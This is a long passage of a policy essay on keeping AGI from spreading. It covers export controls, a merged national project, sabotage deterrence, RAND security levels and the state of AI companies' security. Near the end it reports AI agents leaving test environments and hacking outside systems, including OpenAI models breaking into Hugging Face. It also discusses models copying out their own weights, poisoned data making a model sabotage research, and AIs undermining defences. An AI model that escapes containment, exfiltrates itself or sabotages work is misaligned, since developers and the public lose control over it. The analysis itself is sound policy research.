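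The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, even those working in the United States. On 26 June the department exempted these employees, certain "trusted partners" and the partners' foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

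The government could therefore cut off a dangerous model within a day, but only because Anthropic was running it as a service. An order like this could not switch off a stolen copy. The order's legal basis was also uncertain. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the department had previously advised companies that using software remotely does not count as an export, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

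### One project instead of several

A more drastic proposal is to merge the leading developers into one state-backed project. Barnett and Scher oppose the idea but describe several ways to do it. The US government could take over the companies, form a partnership with them, or start its own project and absorb the others. It could persuade companies to join by offering computing power and help with security, or use legal powers to compel them. For scale, they note that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about half a percent of American GDP in their most expensive years.

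Merging the companies into a single project would leave thieves with fewer targets. Suppose five companies each have an independent 20% chance of having their AGI stolen before good defences exist. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A single project with the same security would have a 20% chance. It would probably attract more attacks than any one of the five, but merging would still reduce the risk unless those attacks raised its chance of theft above 67%. The benefit is smaller if the five companies share weaknesses, such as the same software supplier, because the thefts would then tend to happen together.

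A single project could also apply one standard of protection to everybody, so that a thief could not choose the most careless company. Yudkowsky warns that a merged project is only as secure as its weaker half, but this applies mainly before its managers have imposed that standard. State control does not guarantee secrecy, since Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project.

The third attraction is that American companies would no longer need to cut corners to beat one another. Combining their chips and staff might also increase the American lead, which would leave more time for safety work. If the project's leaders decided that continuing was too dangerous, they would have fewer domestic developers to persuade to stop. But the project would still have foreign rivals, and creating it might convince China to race harder.

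Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low under an American national project but the risks of war, loss of control and lock-in as high. They expect the project to use AI to speed up AI research before anyone knows how to control the results. Other countries might see it as an attempt to dominate them and threaten an attack. If the project succeeded, whoever ran it would also gain great power, which is the main reason some people prefer several developers.

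The low rating for misuse doesn't rule it out, since Barnett and Scher list the spread of dangerous capabilities to terrorists among the ways the project could fail. Merging American companies also would not by itself stop a foreign developer from building AGI, having it stolen or publishing the weights. To keep AGI from spreading, the project would have to absorb or block those developers too, which helps explain the high risk of war.

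Hendrycks and colleagues reject a single American project because they expect China to attack it rather than accept permanent inferiority. Satellites could easily find the huge data centre the project would need. The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thinks this prediction of an attack is too pessimistic. He notes that countries have rarely launched preventive attacks even when it made strategic sense, and doubts that China would risk war over a system whose power nobody had yet seen. But he does not think racing to superintelligence is wise, especially if it forces a rival to speed up too.

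### The cost to research

Strict security would slow research. Scientists would wait for permission to run experiments, discuss their work with fewer colleagues and have less freedom to move data between computers. Safety research might suffer more than other work, because much of it involves testing the newest models in unplanned ways, and a secure company would restrict those models most. Researchers might also be unable to use the best AI systems to help with their experiments.

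Aschenbrenner replies that a company may lose out if it alone accepts a 10% slowdown, but that the country gains if every company does. Progress at 90% of full speed gives the United States a lead only if China can't steal the results. He also thinks the government will eventually insist on strict security, and that companies will find it less disruptive to adapt gradually than to change everything during a crisis.

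He contrasts a lead of one to two years with one of one to two months, which allows an estimate of how much slowing would be worthwhile. Suppose good security preserves a lead of 12 months and poor security leaves only two. If the leader spends the whole lead on safety research, and good security halves the speed of that work, it still gets the equivalent of six months' research instead of two. Security would have to slow the research by more than five-sixths before the longer lead produced less of it. But security could also shorten the lead by slowing progress on AI itself, and a developer might use the time to build a more powerful model instead of making the present one safe.

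Nevo suggests developing the tools for SL5 now and deciding later which to use, so that preparation alone would not slow AI. This would save time in an emergency, though researchers would still have to learn to work under unfamiliar rules. Adapting gradually, as Aschenbrenner advises, would avoid that problem, but some of the slowdown would come earlier.

### Security and the incentive to race

If a country can steal its rival's AGI, it has less reason to build its own first. Better security might therefore encourage both countries to race, because winning is more valuable and losing more frightening when the loser can't catch up by theft.

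Suppose each country values being the only one with AGI at 100, sharing it at 60 and having none at 0. If the loser of the race to AGI steals the winner's AGI with probability *t*, the winner can expect 60*t* + 100(1 − *t*) and the loser 60*t*. Winning is worth 100(1 − *t*) more than losing. If better security reduces *t* from 90% to 10%, this difference rises from 10 to 90, so each country has a much stronger incentive to come first.

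Barnett and Scher think theft makes racing worse because it lets more competitors work at the frontier. Aschenbrenner fears that a theft just before an intelligence explosion would turn a comfortable American lead into a desperate contest. These replies concern theft during the race, while the example above considers only theft at the end. A country that is years behind and can't steal might give up, or it might spend far more on its own research. Its response probably depends on how far behind it is and whether it believes it can still win.

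The objection is also weaker for security aimed at terrorists and criminals. Keeping them out barely changes what a superpower gains by winning, as long as the other superpower can still get in.

### Sabotage and the limits of secrecy

A country that expects to lose the race could instead try to stop the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, each superpower would know that its rivals would sabotage any attempt it made to monopolise superintelligence. The rivals could begin by spying, then secretly disrupt training, openly attack the computers and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that deterred the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other.

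This arrangement seems to need a particular level of security. Barnett and Scher say projects must be secure enough to keep AGI from terrorists but open enough for rival states to see what they are doing and interfere. On RAND's scale, the developer would have to keep out OC3 attackers while OC5 attackers could still get in. SL5 is meant to keep out OC5 attackers as well, which is one reason Hendrycks and his co-authors do not recommend it.

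A state able to sabotage a model may also be able to steal it. Hendrycks and his co-authors list the theft of model weights as a form of covert sabotage. Deterrence that depends on spying could therefore spread AGI to several intelligence services, even if it prevented a race to superintelligence. The plan would still keep AGI from spreading widely if every service guarded its copy, but a leak from one of them could undo that.

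Rivals would have less need to break into one another's computers if they agreed to let inspectors confirm that nobody was training a forbidden model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors, though they describe the technology as speculative. An AI could examine secret code on site and report only whether the project had broken the rules, so a developer could protect its weights from theft without hiding what it was building. Rival governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspector.

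SL5 would not make sabotage impossible either. A rival could still bomb a data centre or cut its power without access to the weights. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that burying a large data centre to protect it could raise its total cost to several hundred billion dollars and make construction take three to five times as long, and rivals could attack it during that time. Stronger computer security would therefore still let rivals deter a developer by threatening sabotage, but it would remove some of their less violent options and so make a confrontation more dangerous.

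thezvi supports controls on chips but doubts that threats of sabotage would work reliably. Each side would have to recognise that the other was close to superintelligence and believe that it would risk a major conflict to prevent it. North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Sabotage might also gain only a few months, since a developer can keep backups and resume training. Chip controls and better protection against criminals do not depend on these threats, so governments could adopt them even if deterrence by sabotage failed.

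## The case for several developers and wide access

Merging the leading AI companies would leave thieves with fewer targets, but it would also give whoever ran the merged project more power than any one company. Some researchers think this concentration of power is the bigger danger and would rather keep several developers. Others think nobody can stop AGI from spreading for long, and that governments should use whatever time they have to prepare.

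The same person can hold both views, but keeping several developers makes preparation more urgent. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which AI systems people build and who gets them becomes harder as the number of developers grows. They want societies to adapt, which means reducing the harm an AI capability would cause once it had spread to a given extent. Anyone who favours several developers therefore has to show either that all of them can guard their AGI or that the world could cope if one of them failed.

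### The power of a single project

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar compare one AGI project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough note for discussion published by their research organisation, Forethought. Their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that merging Western projects would be good. Their best guess is that merging them would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they call this very uncertain.

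A single project would have more chips, money and staff than any of the companies it replaced. Few people outside it would have both the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. Competing companies have to offer customers better models quickly and cheaply, but a single project would have less need to sell its best models and could keep them to itself, leaving everyone else much weaker by comparison. It would probably also be closer to the US government, since a president dealing with several companies would have less time for each.

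In the worst case, a small group could use the project's AGI to take permanent control of the country. No other Western developer would have systems able to match that AGI. The group might also make the AGI secretly serve them while appearing to serve the public, and there would be fewer independent experts to discover this.

A government could try to limit the project's power by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, or by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in media companies. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would be as reliable as competition. A monopoly that sells its models only because of a rule could stop once it was powerful enough to ignore the rule, whereas a company with rivals would lose business if it stopped.

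Barnett and Scher reply that AI seems likely to produce massive economic inequality even with several developers. They accept that having several developers may make a seizure of power less likely, but argue that someone could still seize it through methods such as extortion. They think the overall effect on the distribution of power is unclear. These points don't contradict Davidson and Hadshar, who claim only that a single project would make the danger worse.

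The reply is more troubling if one of several companies gets far ahead, because the others could no longer restrain it. To prevent this, Davidson and Hadshar suggest outside oversight and a requirement that the leader offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader might also have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. That would narrow the lead, but every buyer would hold a copy that somebody could steal.

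### Racing and theft with one project or several

Merging Western companies would reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project might still compete, and regulation could restrain several companies without a merger. Competition can also encourage safety. It gives companies a reason to look for faults in their rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

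The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. A merger might not increase the American lead if China merged its own developers too or delayed the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also slow the project, and politicians who created it to beat China might find it hard to pause. Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that the race with China would intensify.

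They think a single project would probably be harder to steal from. It would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on them and access to the government's best protection. But it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. If it grew much larger than the companies it replaced, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than all of them combined. So they can't say whether a merger would make theft more or less likely. They expect it to protect AGI better against weaker thieves than against China, which would have both the means and a stronger motive to attack.

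This concession is significant because people who want mass harm are more likely to be among the weaker thieves. Davidson and Hadshar still prefer several developers, partly because they think the US government could and would provide or require good enough security for all of them. They add that they are not security experts and may be wrong about this.

Each of several companies would need to be much more secure than a single project for the arrangement to be equally safe. If thefts were independent, each of five companies would need to keep its chance of theft to about 2% for the total chance to stay at 10%. Aschenbrenner's security expert thought that even getting below 10% would take something close to a government project.

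Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) has since examined how desirable it would be for governments to develop AGI together and what form such a project should take, though most of the series is unfinished work that the researchers do not plan to continue. A joint project could share control among several governments, but it would still need to protect its AGI from theft, including by member governments' spies.

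### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that AI requires exceptional controls. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments should deal with catastrophic risks mainly by building resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect AI to transform society over decades.

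They defended this view in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in the first half of 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their account of AI's slow economic effects but thought AI's dangers could justify banning some products. They replied that the two questions need different arguments. AI changes the economy slowly because companies have to develop products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. Attackers don't have to do any of this, so slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse. The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well society prepares.

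Supporters of wide access think nonproliferation would delay the spread of AGI by a few months at most. Nuclear controls work fairly well because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, the main techniques are well known, and rivals can match the best models within months. To gain more time, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even ordinary customers' online access to capable models. New technologies would then keep prompting calls for the same kind of control.

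In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It feared that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police. Courts and officials eventually relaxed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and commerce. Kapoor and Narayanan treat this as a warning against controlling technology too quickly. The comparison is imperfect, because encryption can't help anyone design a weapon that kills millions of people.

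Kapoor and Narayanan also cite software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed unaided people for years and have always been free to download, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The early internet was still dangerous, and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and accept that restricting access might help briefly. In biology, they would focus on what an attacker needs besides information, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

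Many agencies and organisations must act to build resilience, while a president can restrict a model with a single order. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little so far and is bad at this kind of policy. Narayanan was more reassuring in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank audience, where he summed up readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." Even if resilience would work, governments may not pay for it in time.

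The 2025 essay describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities. Even if they are right about the median, the risk of catastrophe could still be substantial. Their view therefore conflicts with the claim that catastrophe is the most likely outcome, but it is compatible with the claim that governments should plan for one.

### Preparing before everyone has it

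In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agreed with advocates of strict controls that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them and that society was not ready. But she disagreed that the only answer was to keep dangerous AI away from those people indefinitely.

Her reason is that the most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, while reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. She thinks a system that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Controls on large clusters might therefore help a government manage the most advanced AI, but they would only briefly prevent people from getting a system that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

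She asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching large stocks and enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes widely available. Governments could use this time to develop vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies improve their computer security. They could lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of new models or by predicting dangerous abilities earlier.

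Suppose a dangerous model costs $100 million to train and the people who might misuse it can spend $100,000. The cost has to fall by a factor of 1,000 before they can afford it. That takes three years if the cost falls tenfold a year, and 18 months if it falls a hundredfold a year. Predicting the dangerous ability a year in advance would add a year of preparation in both cases.

Theft could end this period almost immediately, because a thief does not pay for training. Toner's plan therefore needs good security for a limited time, even though she rejects indefinite nonproliferation. She thinks many people who say they want nonproliferation really want to delay open releases by a year or two, stop China from stealing American models and give defenders a head start. She regards that view as close to her own.

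### Defenders who can keep up

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". This means speeding up technologies that do more to protect people than to help attackers, without giving central authorities more power. He distrusts central control partly because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI disaster, and governments tend to exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

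Buterin favors some restrictions on AI development. If superintelligence might be only about five years away, he would make people legally liable for harm done with AI. He suggests extending this liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, to give them a reason to secure it.

If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep working. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so no army could easily exempt itself. He calls both measures temporary, because he expects a laptop to match what a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

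In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applied these ideas to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, a superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objected that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that if the strongest AI could cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors that detect new diseases.

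Buterin concludes that defence is unrealistic only where one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. On this view, some spread of AI protects people by giving more of them the means to defend themselves. Yudkowsky counts every new holder of AGI as another chance of disaster, while Buterin counts each one as a possible defender as well.

This works only if the leading AI does not run everyone's police and armed forces, hack all their defences at once or persuade people not to defend themselves. Buterin thinks even an imperfect defence could help, because an already powerful AI might not risk an attack that could partly fail. Terrorists would be harder to deter in this way.

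Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that hostility to open-source AI could be risky and that relying on a single dominant AI was dangerous. But he thought defenders six months behind would probably lose if AI was improving quickly enough. Making an AI trustworthy might set a company back by more than three months. And if all the most advanced AIs had goals that conflicted with people's interests, they could sabotage the defences people asked them to build.

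In the same discussion, Davidson disagreed about the six months. He argued that defenders could still succeed if they were somewhat behind, because an AI would need years to build up the physical means to take over. He also took Buterin's argument as a reason to oppose a single AGI project, since the world might survive even if only one of several companies learned to make its AI safe. Another participant replied that even hundreds of companies might provide no more defenders than one, because they would train their systems with similar methods and data and so might make the same mistakes.

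Yudkowsky raised a more practical doubt, asking why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis if defensive AI reliably came first. His point applies to Toner's argument as well as Buterin's, because time to prepare helps only if people use it.

### If AGI is more powerful than they expect

Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. They say they might have to reconsider if that danger, or the spread of world-ending technology, outweighed the danger of concentrated power. That would not necessarily lead them to support a single project, because a more powerful AGI would also make a monopoly more frightening. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would in effect become a world government, in which case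 the number of developers might stop mattering.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have time to adjust. If AGI could quickly invent attacks nobody was ready for, they would have to concede that resilience might come too late. They could still answer that nonproliferation would not work either, because making AGI more dangerous would not make it easier to contain. They warn that if governments rely on restrictions and neglect resilience, a cheaper way to train models could leave everyone exposed at once. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

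Toner herself concedes that if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she wouldn't "particularly like our chances." She still thinks using the available time well is better than trying to restrict access indefinitely. Her argument concerns people who misuse AI, and she is less confident that adaptation would help against an AI that tried to take over on its own.

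Buterin can accept a very powerful AGI as long as others have something nearly as good. His hopes for defence depend on no developer getting far ahead, which is one reason he favours slowing the development of superintelligence. Keeping everyone's capabilities close would not be enough if attacking remained much easier than defending. He says such a world faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking permanent power by promising protection. He calls his arguments speculative and warns against treating them as near-certain.

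### Where the three positions disagree

The people who expect catastrophe, those who want to prevent the spread of AGI and those who favour several developers or wide access disagree about four questions:

1. Can developers keep AGI from thieves? Yudkowsky doubts that they can even keep their ideas secret, Nevo thinks a government effort could stop the most capable states, and Davidson and Hadshar need good security at every company.
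2. Would the loss of one AGI lead to wide spread? Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that chip controls and cooperation between states would prevent it. Toner expects any given ability to spread eventually, even without a theft.
3. Who would misuse AGI? The answers include terrorists, careless developers, frightened governments, militaries and the leaders of a single project. Restricting access helps against some of these people but gives others more power.
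4. Would defences hold? Buterin thinks they could if defenders had nearly equal AI, while Barnett and Scher expect some weapons to remain much easier to use than to stop.

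## Whether every developer can keep attackers out

The argument depends on several developers having AGI and at least one of them losing it to attackers. Nobody can yet observe whether several developers will have AGI, but two leading companies have made similar forecasts. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028 and a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor. Both companies have a commercial interest in sounding close to AGI, so the dates may be too early. But the forecasts suggest that neither company expects to be the only one with AGI for long.

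The companies' safety policies also take close rivals into account. According to ailabwatch, a site that monitors AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI and Anthropic have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous capability without similar protection. Google DeepMind has written that its precautions may depend on whether others adopt them. A company that expected to be far ahead would need such clauses less.

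At the end of September 2026, the American congressman Ro Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for records of attempts to steal their model weights, according to Alper in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Five is therefore a reasonable guess at the number of American companies whose weights are worth stealing, though they may not all reach AGI at the same time. If one reaches it a year before the others, thieves will have only one AGI to steal during that year.

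### How thieves could get in

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways for an attacker to get closer to a company's weights. They range from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, equipment tampering and armed break-ins. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies. It included a method if there was evidence of real-world use, if several experts said it had been used, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work.

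The experts also estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation. RAND reported the results in five bands, from at most 20% to more than 80%. The number of methods in each band shows how much the chance of success depends on the attacker.

| Attacker | Methods with at most a 20% chance | Methods with more than a 60% chance | Methods with more than an 80% chance |
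|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 9 | 13 | 2 |
| OC4: leading institutions, standard operations | 1 | 18 | 9 |
| OC5: top states, top-priority operations | 0 | 29 | 20 |

These are the chances that a method brings an attacker closer to the weights, not the chances of stealing a model. RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company at SL1. If a theft takes three steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the whole operation has a 12.5% chance of success. But a persistent attacker who mounts five independent operations of this kind has a 49% chance that at least one works.

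The estimates could also be too low. RAND points out that the most advanced intruders usually stay hidden for years, and many of its national security experts said the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public. The experts agreed fairly well about what amateurs and criminals can do but much less about states, so the estimates are least certain for the attackers most likely to succeed.

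### What the upper security levels demand

Each security level includes everything required by the levels below it. The table gives some of the main additions at SL3, SL4 and SL5.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of the weights | Dedicated machines under central control | Isolated storage, with a hardware limit on outgoing data | A completely isolated network, except for copies in production use |
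| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |
| People | A programme to detect insider threats | Occasional integrity tests for staff; vetting of investors | Supervision of everybody who has physical access |
| Suppliers | Security to match the company's own | Audited and validated hardware | Hardware and software made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

The hardware limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being large. At 100 kilobytes a second, a two-terabyte file would take about 231 days to send out, which gives the company a long time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought the limit would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate use, while others thought it would be ineffective and very disruptive. A popular AI service sends out a great deal of text, so a limit tight enough to stop a thief could also interfere with customers' use.

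They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted on no more than a few dozen, while others thought so large a cut was unnecessary or impractical. As a partial solution, RAND suggests letting researchers use the model through restricted software that makes the weights hard to copy.

SL5 requires equipment that companies could not simply buy in 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed purpose-built data centres with one-way data links and mathematically verified designs for the most important components. Operators would have to accept limited connections and fixed software. The design protects models after training, so it would not by itself protect a developer that was still training its AGI.

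### Where the companies stand

Public evidence suggests that the leading companies are around SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states. In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She thought a few might have started on SL4, while some were much less secure. Thiergart helps lead the SL5 Task Force, which works with AI companies on security, so she is better informed than most outsiders. But she called this her own estimate and did not name the companies in each group.

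The Financial Times similarly reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says the claim came from two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify it. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* describes both companies as below SL3. The difference matters because a company below SL3 may be unable to keep out a capable criminal group.

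In the replies reported in Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, neither company claimed to be protected against the strongest states. Anthropic acknowledged that it needed to invest more to resist advanced state attackers and said this would require cooperation with government. OpenAI said security was a main priority and that it had many layers of protection, some of which use AI.

The companies' published plans seem to fall short of what the threat requires. In an undated review, ailabwatch said OpenAI's "High" security standard sounded like SL2 or slightly better but was too vague to assess properly. Google DeepMind recommended security at about SL4 once humans are basically out of the loop in AI research, but gave few details. Anthropic said it had met its own "ASL-3" standard, which did not cover attacks by state programmes specifically targeting the company or by about ten unusually capable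 non-state groups. The standard also did not cover insiders who could request access to systems that handle the weights.

ailabwatch considers the exception for insiders particularly serious. An outsider who takes over an employee's account or computer can do much of what the employee can, so a company that is vulnerable to many insiders is vulnerable to many outsiders too. Anthropic also planned a higher standard that would stop theft by states, but had not specified it. The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so the review is better evidence of how it planned than of its present rules.

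None of these claims comes from a published outside audit. ailabwatch compared documents without testing any systems, Thiergart relied on her contact with companies, and the Financial Times reported assessments described by unnamed people. Even an honest company would struggle to prove how secure it is, because fully describing its defences would help attackers. This secrecy also weakens agreements between companies, because each may suspect the others of cutting corners.

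### The SL5 standard and its timetable

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to protect AI from the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It aims for developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to do so, but does not expect them to operate at SL5 all the time.

In March 2026 the group published a preliminary standard, version 0.1, which focuses on measures that take years to prepare. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it, though this does not commit either company to adopting it. Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise the draft substantially and have left many necessary controls for later versions.

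Under the standard, a developer would do its research on a network with no outside connection. Sealed sections of that network, called Weight Enclaves, would hold the weights and run only approved code. Each enclave would have to fit inside a single facility, and hardware would limit how much data could leave the enclave. Staff would have to carry anything over that limit on encrypted storage devices.

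This last rule could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day by physical delivery, but they call the idea speculative. They also ask whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be secure enough to replace the deliveries.

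Buildings, hardware and staff determine the timetable because a developer can't quickly add them in an emergency:

- The buildings would follow American rules for facilities that hold classified information, including controlled entrances and shielding against electronic eavesdropping. These are much easier to plan before construction than to add to a working data centre.
- AI chips would need to protect the weights even if an attacker controlled the computer around them. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do this only partly, and commercial designs generally do not allow for physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to ask for them while manufacturers are still designing the chips.
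- People with access to the most sensitive areas would need deep background checks and would have to work in pairs. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help.

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said government clearances were too slow for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are not American citizens. She also doubted that leading engineers would agree to move to data centres in the desert. More money would not quickly solve either problem.

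AGI could arrive before SL5 does. OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, but a developer that had everything ready and began activating SL5 at the end of 2028 might not finish until the middle of 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that on the default path SL5 probably won't arrive before AI has automated AI research. Thiergart thought in 2025 that the effort was about three years late but could still succeed.

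A developer would also have to want to use SL5. The network the standard describes has no outside connection, so it could not serve a model directly to the public. Thiergart and colleagues argue that a company with automated researchers would get more value from internal research than from customers, which would make isolation easier to accept. Nevo and ailabwatch both expect that no company would accept the cost and slower progress unilaterally.

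### What intruders have taken so far

Model weights have leaked before. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cites the leaks of a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. However, neither company was then protecting anything close to AGI.

There appears to have been no publicly confirmed theft of a leading developer's closed weights between October and early December 2026. Alper reported in September that few cases of weight theft were known, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had often accused Chinese companies of distillation, which needs only a model's outputs. This record is somewhat reassuring, but companies might not notice a theft by a state, or might not announce one they noticed.

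Other incidents have exposed weaknesses without giving anyone the weights. Thiergart mentioned a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. In April 2026 unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor. They gained access to the model but not its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. The incident is still relevant to theft, because a vendor can give attackers a way round the developer's own defences.

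In July 2026 OpenAI's models left a testing environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and was still investigating.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has reported that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked secure outside systems, and Meta and Google say they have seen similar behaviour, according to Alper. These cases show that leading companies have failed to contain their own models, though none involved the theft of AGI. An agent that can leave its test environment may not have access to its own weights, but one that did might be able to copy itself out without a human thief.

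Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI with the wrong goals as a kind of insider threat. Many defences against spies, including isolated networks and limits on outgoing data, would also restrict such an AI. The first version of their standard contains no measures specifically for such an AI. Thiergart thinks strong containment could gain time but that nobody could contain a superintelligence indefinitely.

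### Criminals, insiders and leading states

A criminal group would have a realistic chance against a developer at SL2 and a much smaller one against a developer that had fully implemented SL3. RAND's experts estimated that such groups have a better than 60% chance of succeeding against a poorly protected company through bribery or extortion, so good software alone is not enough to keep them out. The group would still have to move a very large file without anyone noticing.

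An insider can skip much of this work because he already has a pass and an account, and his colleagues may not find his behaviour suspicious. RAND's SL2 leaves out insider threats, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. SL3 limits the damage by requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions and by monitoring those who use the weights. It can do less to protect algorithmic insights, some of which employees carry in their heads.

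Leading states can combine all these approaches. They can place a candidate in a job, intercept communications, corrupt a supplier and wait for years. A developer at SL3 should not expect to stop a determined attempt by one of them, although its defences may make the theft slower and easier to detect. Even SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop only most of the operations they are designed to counter.

A developer may also have to keep out its own government. RAND warns that security will be significantly harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services use the power of the state at home. Those services may be able to get in with legal authority or armed police instead of hacking.

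On the available evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to keep out most criminals, but probably not a leading state that makes stealing their weights a top priority. The less secure developers Thiergart mentioned may not be able to keep out even criminals.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders

AI can help both attackers and defenders find flaws in software. Thiergart described how someone used OpenAI's o3 model in May 2025 to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, a widely used operating system. An attacker could exploit such a flaw, while a defender could report it and protect everyone who installed the fix.

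AI developers have some advantages over attackers. They can examine their own source code and use their newest models before outsiders can. ailabwatch expects AI to speed up some security work dramatically before SL5 becomes necessary. It suggests that companies focus for now on the work that AI will not speed up much, and on whatever would let AI do the rest.

But an attacker needs only one route to the weights, and several routes don't depend on faulty software. A better model can't quickly rebuild a data centre or make a dishonest employee loyal. The developer's own AI systems also create a new way in. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers could hide harmful material in the data a company collects, which might corrupt a model or make it sabotage research. They say nobody can yet reliably detect such tampering by a sophisticated attacker.

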